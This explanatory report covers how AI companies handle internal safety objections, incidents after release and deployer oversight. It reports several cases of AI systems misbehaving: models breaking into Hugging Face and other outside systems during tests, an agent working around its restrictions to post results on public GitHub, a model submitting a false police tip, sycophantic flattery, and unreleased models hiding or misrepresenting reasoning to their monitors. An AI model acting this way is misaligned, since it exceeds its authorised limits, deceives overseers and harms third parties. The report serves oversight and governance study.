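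Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model, after hearing from staff and outside experts. Before going ahead, they share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. Employees can report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously. Anthropic has since revised the policy. In February 2026, it withdrew a pledge to pause in circumstances like those OpenAI faced that August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

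Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a critical level of ability cannot go into general release until an "appropriate corporate governance body", such as the company's AGI Safety Council, finds the safety case adequate. On paper, such a council has more power than OpenAI's advisory group, but the framework does not explain how members settle a disagreement.

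| Company | Who can only object or advise | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testers, other employees, Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate, the nonprofit's safety committee, the board |
| Anthropic (May 2025 policy) | Testers, other employees, outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025 framework) | Testers, other employees | The council that reviews the safety case |

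OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training runs give a veto to each of the senior leaders who review a run. If four leaders each had a 30% chance of backing an objection, independently, the chance that at least one would back it is $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%. Leaders who work together rarely judge independently, so the real advantage over a single reviewer is smaller. Multiple vetoes also make it easier for a mistaken objection to stop a run.

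### Who gets a hearing

Safety staff in older industries are in a similar position. They rarely run the operation they are trying to keep safe, so they have to persuade the managers who do. *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2017) reviews the research on this role and groups the factors that shape it as institutional, such as formal duties and reporting lines; relational, such as managers' trust; and individual, such as a safety professional's own beliefs about what prevents accidents. An objector therefore needs more than a direct line to the chief executive.

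*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (2019) distinguishes "safety work" from "the safety of work". Safety work includes audits, forms and reports, while the safety of work depends on how likely the job is to hurt someone. Staff can spend their days on safety work and do little to make the job safer. An AI company's safety team could end up in the same position if it mainly documented decisions that others had made.

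The safety researcher David Woods has argued that a safety group has to be independent, involved, informed and informative. These qualities are hard to combine. OpenAI's advisory group is involved and informed, but its members are appointed by the people they advise. The nonprofit's committee is more independent, but its part-time members depend on the company for information.

Research on technology companies has mostly covered responsible-AI staff, who look for harms such as biased decisions. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Companies most often acted only under outside pressure, such as from the press or regulators. It was unclear whose job the work was, and staff incentives often conflicted with the company's stated principles.

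Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed roughly 25 technology workers for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* and found three main obstacles to ethics work. Companies organised their work around product launches, which made it hard to prioritise ethics. They set goals using metrics, and ethical harms are difficult to quantify. They reorganised teams so often that staff lost the contacts and knowledge they relied on. People who raised concerns took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

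*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 21 people who work on software and a survey of 115. Their ability to act on an ethical concern depended heavily on their position. People whose income or visa depended on the job had less freedom to refuse work or resign.

Many concerns never reach a manager. When Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An exploratory study of employee silence*, 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with their boss. A company that receives few objections may therefore have few problems, or its staff may be afraid to report them.

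The interview studies are small, and people who felt ignored may have been more willing to take part. None of the studies focused on the teams that test frontier models for catastrophic risks. Those teams may well have more influence, since governments and outside evaluators also examine the test results. But they still work towards launch dates, and some of what they notice is hard to put into numbers.

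### How warnings become routine

An objection can also fail because people have become used to the problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. It starts when a system does something its designers did not expect. Engineers investigate, find a reason to accept it, and nothing goes wrong on the next flight. They then judge the next surprise against what they have already accepted, so each one can be a little worse than the last.

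Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights, although the design did not allow for any damage. The shuttle returned safely each time, and by January 1986 the program had completed 24 successful flights. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss rule out only loss rates above about 12%.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster manufacturer, advised against flying in the forecast cold. The coldest previous launch, at 53°F, had produced the worst gas leak past the booster seals. But gas had also leaked on a warm day, and the engineers could not say at what temperature the seals would fail. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, whereas a safety case would have required NASA to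 show that it was safe.

Vaughan concluded that the people involved had mostly followed the rules. A company can therefore drift towards an accident without anyone deciding to put profit before safety.

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for model performance), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are repeating the mistakes behind earlier disasters. They find the same preconditions for disaster across the technology industry, including permanent rush, cultures of "no bad news", and risk management done for its own sake. In the case of the 737 MAX, they write, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had already worked well in a military tanker, although the two aircraft differed in important ways.

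One example from AI is a model that helped decide which patients should get extra care. It used the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients in the United States than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been worried about bias but did not see that their chosen measure hid it.

Kroll and colleagues recommend senior posts for safety staff, rewards for people who habitually find fault, and honest reviews after near misses. The disasters they discuss make these remedies plausible but cannot show how well they work, because many organisations that are rushed and dislike bad news never have a disaster, and a study of disasters leaves them out.

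Something like normalisation may have happened at OpenAI in the weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June 2026 staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". As with the shuttle's seals, the warning is easier to recognise in hindsight.

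### Three decisions at OpenAI

Three decisions at OpenAI are public enough to compare:

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Training pause, August 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | The model's behaviour "felt" slightly off | Models could escape their test environments, and a new one might be able to carry out major cyberattacks | The model was deceptive and went beyond its instructions |
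| Evidence | Testers' impressions | A real break-in, evaluations and expert assessments | Worse results than its predecessor on two evaluations |
| Who decided | OpenAI named nobody | OpenAI named nobody | Head of safety systems explained the decision |
| What followed | Release, then withdrawal within days | Two weeks without some training, longer for the largest run | No release |

OpenAI described the first decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A sycophantic model flatters people and agrees with them too readily. OpenAI had changed how it trained GPT-4o, partly by rewarding answers that users gave a thumbs-up. The updated model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought something was wrong, but they were more concerned about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release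 test for sycophancy.

Despite a few people's unease, OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers and released the update on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the chatbot was praising bad ideas and encouraging harmful impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and said the release had been "the wrong call". People often like being flattered, so user approval had hidden the problem, much as cost hid patients' needs in Kroll's example.

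The company promised to treat problems such as deception and poor reliability as reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them precisely and user tests looked good. Future testers could cite this promise when they had only an impression to report.

The evidence was much stronger in August 2026. Hugging Face had told the police about the break-in by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that tests could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's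 development until those safeguards were in place.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had to prove their objection, and it failed when they could not.

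Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown of Astra possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. The slowdown was short, and OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, confirmed that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The model went on sale as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

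OpenAI based that judgment partly on a new test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. In runs without production safeguards, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59%, and other safeguards had to catch the rest. These are large improvements, but OpenAI wanted to release the model and also designed the tests and decided what result was good enough.

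Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical but did not. The framework therefore required safeguards without specifying them, and OpenAI chose them while the model was on hold. This weakens the claim that the company was simply following its rules, though improvised safeguards may still work.

The third decision came less than four weeks after Astra's release. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had expected the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

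OpenAI shelved a new model because of its deception and unrequested actions, according to Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered staying within authorised limits and reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Testers could probably prove more about this model's problems than they had sensed, the reverse of the GPT-4o case.

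### Commercial pressure or the quality of the evidence

One explanation for such decisions is that commercial pressure overrides evidence. Another is that evidence prevails if it is specific and ignoring it would be costly. A simple model of the choice has room for both. Let $p$ be the chance, as leaders see it, that an objection is correct. Let $L$ be what the company would lose by releasing a model with that fault, and $C$ the cost of delay. Leaders who cared only about the company would delay if

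$$pL > C$$

Suppose a delay costs $10 million and a faulty release costs $100 million. Leaders would delay if they thought the objection had more than a 10% chance of being right. They can easily believe that after a failed test, but may not if a tester is only uneasy. If competition raised the cost of delay to $50 million, they would need to think the chance was more than 50%.

The GPT-4o decision fits both explanations, because the evidence of risk was vague and the figures in favour of release measured what customers liked. The two later decisions are evidence against the idea that pressure always overrides objections. In August, OpenAI made a substantial sacrifice, but only after an incident that it could not have kept secret. Staff had seen warning signs in June and let the test continue. Giving up GPT-6.1 Astra was a smaller sacrifice, because OpenAI had released three other models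 that month, as Gangwar notes, and had GPT-6.2 Astra on sale 50 days after the cancellation.

Specific evidence that is damaging to ignore therefore explains all three outcomes better than pressure alone. But pressure can also affect how specific the evidence is. A tester with three days may only come to suspect a problem that they could have measured in three weeks. Companies also decide which tests to build. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had never run a test for sycophancy, so it had no bad result to overrule.

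The model also leaves out harm to everyone else, except where lawsuits, lost customers or regulators make the company pay for it. OpenAI's restructuring agreements are meant to correct this by requiring the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security decisions.

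Three decisions are a small sample, and they became public for unusual reasons. Users noticed the sycophancy, OpenAI announced the pause itself, and a newspaper found out about GPT-6.1 Astra. The two delays requested by the nonprofit's committee became known only because Kolter had to testify, and outsiders lack details of when and why it requested them. If leaders overrule an objection and nothing goes wrong, or quietly accept one and fix the problem, the public may never hear of it. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often objections succeed. The fact that all three cases come from OpenAI is also weak evidence of whether Anthropic or Google handles objections better.

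Anthropic said publicly in August that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But its models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, which made the claim hard to accept fully.

### Staff who doubt that their models can be released

By November 2026, some of the disagreement inside Anthropic and OpenAI was about whether to release their strongest models at all. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed these models could be released safely. The sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. They said some models hid their reasoning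 or misrepresented it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

Some staff thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would prevent misuse by customers, but not incidents in internal testing such as the Hugging Face break-in. Employees also told Axios they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

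OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published six days before the report, includes alignment tests and close monitoring for models used internally. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said that its responsibility begins in training and that it may hold back even when doing so hurts the company. It said it had delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

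The Axios report, based on two dozen sources, is better evidence that serious objections remain unresolved than of how common they are. Axios did not name the sources or say how many work at either company, and worried people have more reason to call a reporter. But the sources described how the models behaved in tests, which they could have seen for themselves, and neither company denied this in its published reply. The report gives no example of executives releasing a particular model against their staff's advice.

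### Departures and protection for those who speak up

People whose objections fail can leave, and several senior safety staff have left OpenAI. In May 2024 the company disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, and both of the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Five months later, Miles Brundage resigned as adviser on preparing for advanced AI, and OpenAI broke up his team. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, describes these events and reports that the Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, quietly changed leaders twice. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Preparedness team too.

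OpenAI has distributed this work among other teams, and people close to a product may notice problems sooner. But staff then have to find out again who is responsible for what, the difficulty Ali and colleagues described. A former employee told Obsolete that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised on safety or who was working on it. Reorganisation doesn't necessarily stop objections from succeeding, though. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about six weeks after the report on the Preparedness team.

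In May 2024, Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms, but the three safety employees it later dismissed say that some fear remains.

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has protected employees who assess or manage the most serious risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the response, and brief their directors every quarter.

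The protection is narrow. This law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A tester uneasy about GPT-4o's flattery would have struggled to meet that standard. The law also does not specifically protect someone who goes to a newspaper, which is how the GPT-6.1 Astra decision first became public.

Outside assessors may give employees another way to raise safety objections. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover discussions with employees, dispute resolution and the publication of findings. An employee who would not write to a prosecutor might talk to an assessor working on site if managers cannot find out who said what.

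## Checking systems after release

Developers can't test for uses nobody has thought of, so some faults appear only once people start working with a system. What those people learn improves safety only if it reaches someone who can change or withdraw the system.

### From a fault in use to a fix

Suppose a developer launches an AI agent that books travel. The developer starts with a staged rollout to 1% of customers and monitors what the agent does. The agent cancels a trip that a customer wanted to keep, and someone files an incident report. Investigators work out why the agent cancelled the trip and whether the same thing happened to other customers. The people responsible for the safety case revise any claim that the incident contradicts. The developer then repairs the agent, restricts it or withdraws it, much as a manufacturer recalls a faulty medical device. If the fault is dangerous,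 the developer should withdraw the agent before the investigation starts.

The expected number of failures before the fix is

$$N = r \times u \times T$$

where $r$ is the chance of failure per task, $u$ is the number of tasks per day, and $T$ is the number of days from the first failure to the fix. If the agent handles a million tasks a day and fails once in 100,000, it fails ten times a day. A fix that takes 60 days comes after about 600 failures, and one that takes a day comes after ten. During the 1% rollout, even the slow fix would come after only six.

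Rare faults take longer to appear in a small rollout. At 10,000 tasks a day, the developer would need 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing this fault, or 60 days if customers and monitors noticed only half the failures. A first week without failures would be weak evidence that the fault was absent, because the chance of such a week is about 50% even when the fault is present. OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026 were 15 to 22 days apart, so a new version could arrive before the old one's rarer faults had appeared.

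OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which most of the steps for checking a model in use worked. A limited group of staff was using an unreleased model, designed to work alone for very long periods, and it misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not caught. On one occasion, it had instructions to post its results only on the company's Slack. It spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions, where earlier models had stopped, and posted the results on a public GitHub page.

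OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low severity. It gave staff limited access again. However, a replay does not always provoke the same behaviour, and OpenAI evaluated its own safeguards.

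The repair also could not undo the leak. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other people in the same public contest had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. This leak did no harm, but leaking a password or deleting a database would have.

### Incidents that never reach the safety case

In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that even leading companies with formal safety frameworks often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. They also cited an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice.

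Suppose a developer's safety case claims that an agent can't reach the internet, and cites 200 failed escape attempts as evidence. An agent then gets out through a setting everyone had overlooked, and engineers correct it the same afternoon. If nobody tells the author of the safety case, it will still cite the 200 attempts, although they evidently missed at least one way out. The reviewer of the next model will read the safety case, probably without ever seeing the engineers' log, and accept a claim that has already turned out to be false.

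The remedy is mostly good record-keeping. Each claim needs a named owner and a list of the evidence behind it, and each incident report should list the claims that the incident casts doubt on. An incident that contradicts none of the claims may mean that the developer overlooked a hazard.

OpenAI has now put some of this in writing. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. Its September 2026 guidelines for training runs also cover incident investigations. Under EU rules, the company has committed to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration raises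 the risk. At the pace of autumn 2026, OpenAI would release nine or ten models or updates in six months, so these changes will probably prompt more revisions than the six-month check.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies follow such rules, because a safety case may go unrevised either because nothing went wrong or because nobody passed on the news that something had. Governments could compare incident reports with safety documents if they received both in enough detail. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, concludes that the state still has to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

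### Use that starts inside the developer

AI companies use frontier models well before the public can try them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises the account OpenAI published of its process on 18 November 2026. During research, a model trains and works on isolated computers without live internet access. During internal deployment, employees use it for real work outside that isolation. OpenAI then releases it to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

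When OpenAI deploys a model internally, the model gets access to the internet and to the company's Slack, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. Before internal deployment, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch it when it does not, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. Outside organisations test the most capable models as part of the preparation for public release, so a model may have worked on OpenAI's own systems for some time before an outsider examines it.

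Research can also involve larger operations than most customers would attempt. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Nobody can read the work of 10,000 agents in real time, and a model at this stage has not finished its safety training.

Charnock and colleagues think the main gap in outside testing is that it mostly happens before deployment and through external interfaces, while much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern their models internally. They recommend that evaluators working inside a company examine at least how the company monitors its own agents, what it permits them to do, and whether the models behave as intended.

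At a briefing on 29 September 2026, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said that developers often leave safeguards off inside the company. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes him as saying that internal models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan did not point to a specific case, but statements from OpenAI and Anthropic support part of his criticism. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said the Claude models that broke into three companies during tests were running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions.

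Testers have a good reason to switch some safeguards off. If a model refuses every hacking request, a hacking test measures only its refusals. For the same reason, SecureBio tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. This justifies removing the filters that block answers, but not the monitoring that would reveal whether an agent has left its test environment, and that monitoring is needed most when the filters are off.

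OpenAI appears to have accepted this. By November it was monitoring all internal use of models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), and it acknowledged that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. This is OpenAI's own account, and the outside assessors it took on that month could help to check it.

Government testers have had similar trouble. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, and could not resume most of its work until around 1 October. Incidents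 during testing therefore also reduce the time available for testing.

### How quickly companies found and reported incidents

The best-known incident of 2026 began in late June. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what OpenAI's agents did from 26 June to 13 July, a period that includes the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident on 5 July, the day after one of its internal services failed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

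On 16 July, Hugging Face told the public it had been attacked, and OpenAI acknowledged its models' role by 21 July. OpenAI's full report and the outside investigation followed on 26 August. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that even then OpenAI had not disclosed everything.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

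On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about actions Claude took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to find and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

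The dates are clear enough in three cases to compare them:

| Incident | Happened | Company noticed | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Late June to mid-July | Security response from 5 July; own models identified later | 16 July by Hugging Face, by 21 July by OpenAI |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | About two months later | 9 October |
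| OpenAI research agent gains limited internet access | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | By 26 September |

The last case suggests that OpenAI's monitoring had improved. In July its monitors failed to flag what the agents were doing. In September they flagged within 15 minutes an agent that had put questions to an outside chatbot, and a person began to check three minutes later. But the incidents differed in scale and kind, so better monitoring may explain only part of the better result.

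Most of the delay in September came from the people responding. Staff stopped the work two and a half hours later, according to 日本時事新聞. If this was a top-priority alert, they far exceeded OpenAI's 30-minute limit. The company now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but this would have saved little time in September because staff were slow to give the order. Work now also pauses automatically when monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet, which addresses that delay more directly.

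After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. It also lets any employee propose an incident for public disclosure, and its Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. This makes it harder for one manager to suppress a report, although the company still makes the final decision.

Early disclosure tends to be less accurate. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and later had to correct the length of the attack, the description of the data involved and a statement about a third party. Still, the first notice on 16 July gave other companies a chance to look for the same intruder. Waiting for a polished account would have delayed them by ten days or more, so a short notice followed by dated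 corrections seems the better practice.

The known incidents may be a small part of the total. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the state says the company's agents escaped from test environments. Such incidents may also become harder to find. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

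### What a bank has to check for itself

Most organisations that use AI have no part in building it. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, concludes that no single company can ensure that an AI agent is reliable and secure. Developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects share the responsibility.

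A hypothetical bank buys an agent to handle disputed card payments. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up transactions and can refund up to $500. The supplier's system card and technical documents describe the model in general, but they can't describe how it behaves with this bank's customers, records and permissions.

| Question | Supplier's documents | Bank's own test | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
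| Does the agent decide disputes correctly? | General scores for reasoning and tool use | Past disputes with known outcomes | Disputes team, then independent validators |
| Can a customer trick it? | Average resistance to hidden instructions | Attacks through the bank's own forms and attachments | Security team |
| How much can one error cost? | Nothing about the bank's systems | Whether separate software enforces the $500 limit | IT staff and validators |
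| Is a new version still safe? | Version number and release notes | The same tests again before the switch | Disputes team and validators |
| Do the controls work in practice? | Nothing | A sample of logs and incident reports | Internal audit |

The division of labour in the last column has a precedent in American banking. In 2011, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risks of quantitative models. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, explains that the guidance made the bank responsible for a model's errors even if a vendor had built the model. The staff who own a model, a separate validation team and internal auditors each have a role, and informed people outside the project are supposed to challenge the model.

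The amount of testing depends on what the bank wants to claim. Suppose it handles 20,000 disputes a month and wants to claim that the agent decides no more than 0.1% of them, or 20 a month, wrongly. By the rule of three, the agent would have to decide 3,000 test disputes without an error. Checking those decisions at ten minutes each would take one person 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. If the supplier updated the model every month, the bank would need three people just to repeat this test.

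Using old disputes saves most of that time. Software can compare the agent's decision with the recorded outcome, and staff need to read only the cases that differ. If 5% differ, staff have 150 cases to read, which takes 25 hours. But the bank's past decisions contain mistakes too, and an agent that repeats them will pass.

The bank should assume that some deliberate attacks will succeed. Bengio and colleagues found in 2025 that attackers who hid instructions in the text a model reads succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries, on models released up to July of that year. At that rate, if 100 fraudsters each made ten attempts, about 50 would get through. If ordinary software outside the model limited each of them to one refund of at most $500, the bank would lose no more than about $25,000. If only the model's instructions set the limit, the loss would have no such ceiling.

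A change of use can also alter the bank's legal position. The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk. A deployer of a high-risk system has to arrange oversight by competent people, monitor the system, keep logs and make sure the data it feeds in is relevant. If the bank turned its disputes agent into one that scores loan applications, it could take on the heavier duties of a provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Most of the bank's earlier evidence would be about handling disputes rather than scoring loans, even though the software might hardly change.

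### Adoption and governance in numbers

Many suppliers give customers little public information about safety testing. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. For 25, the developers had published no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Some of these developers may share results privately. A large bank can demand them before signing a contract, but a small customer such as a dental practice probably can't.

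Among deployers, more have adopted AI agents than have worked out how to govern them. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* cites figures for banking, where 70% of firms use agents in some way and fewer than 12% describe their governance strategy as well defined and resourced. If both figures describe the same firms, at least 58% use agents without such a strategy. "In some way" may include small trials, which would make the gap less worrying.

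The professional association IAPP and the company Credo AI ran a broader survey for a 2025 report, questioning more than 670 professionals in 45 countries. About 77% of the organisations were working on AI governance, rising to close to 90% among those already using AI. The true share is probably lower, because people whose organisations work on AI governance are more likely to answer a survey about it.

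"Working on governance" can also mean writing a policy. About half of the governance professionals in the survey worked in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. They can decide who may use an agent and for what, but few of them could run the bank's 3,000 test disputes or look for hidden instructions in an attachment. An IBM survey found that 26% of companies had a chief AI officer, up from 11% two years earlier. That increase doesn't establish that more companies are checking their systems, because the same person may be responsible for both spreading AI through the company and restraining it.

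### Whether every deployer needs its own safety staff

According to the essay, every organisation that uses AI needs people directly responsible for the AI's safety. Its main evidence is the practice of other industries. Airlines run their own safety departments although Boeing and Airbus build the aircraft. Hospitals report faults in medical devices because the manufacturer never sees the patients. Cloud providers secure their data centres and leave customers to secure what they put there. In each case, some hazards arise only where the product is in use. The same is true of AI, since an attacker can't hijack an agent's permissions until a deployer has granted them.

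In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI urges governments to require developers, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI benefits if others share the responsibility, but the proposal would bind it too.

The obvious difficulty is finding enough people. The whole AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, far too few for every bank to have one, let alone every company. The essay responds that deployers mostly need different skills. Understanding what happens inside a model takes a rare specialist with access to the model. Setting permissions, testing an agent on local cases and responding when it fails are closer to existing work in security and quality control, and companies can train people to do them. This seems right for the tests in the bank's table, none of which requires access to the model's internals.

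The argument is harder to apply to small firms. According to the essay, companies employ about 1 to 1.5 security staff per 100 employees. At the same ratio, a bank with 5,000 employees would have 50 to 75 people for AI safety, and a firm with 20 would have about a quarter of one person's time. Such a firm can't run thousands of trials and has to rely on its supplier and on outside assurance.

For common uses, shared checks may produce better evidence than each firm could gather alone. A supplier with 10,000 small customers can detect a fault that each customer would meet once in 30 years. An independent assessor could test one standard set-up, such as an agent that answers customers' emails and can't spend money, and issue a certificate that all 10,000 firms could use. A $200,000 assessment would then cost $20 per firm.

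The arrangement works only while firms keep to the standard set-up. If a firm connects the agent to its bank account, for example, neither the supplier's evidence nor the certificate covers what the agent can now do. The firm's owner may not realise this, so suppliers should block such changes by default or warn customers that the changes fall outside the tested use.

The 2011 banking guidance let small institutions reduce their controls, but not eliminate them. A firm of 20 people can still name one employee who knows what the agent is allowed to do, can switch it off, and reports its mistakes to the supplier. Without those reports, a supplier with 10,000 customers would be no more likely to notice a fault than any single customer.

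## Vehicles, medical devices and industrial machinery

Cars, medical devices and factory machines can injure people, so they came under safety rules long before they contained software that learns from data. The rules differ in when someone outside the company reviews the safety evidence. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks afterwards. A company that makes software for reading medical scans usually needs clearance before selling it. Builders of industrial machinery follow engineering standards that set a tolerable failure rate for each protective function.

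### The safety case for a driverless car

The best-known standard for such a safety case is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories published in April 2020. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes it as the car industry's first standard dedicated to fully autonomous vehicles. The 281-page standard sets out what a company must argue, and back with evidence, before it calls a vehicle acceptably safe, but it contains no driving test.

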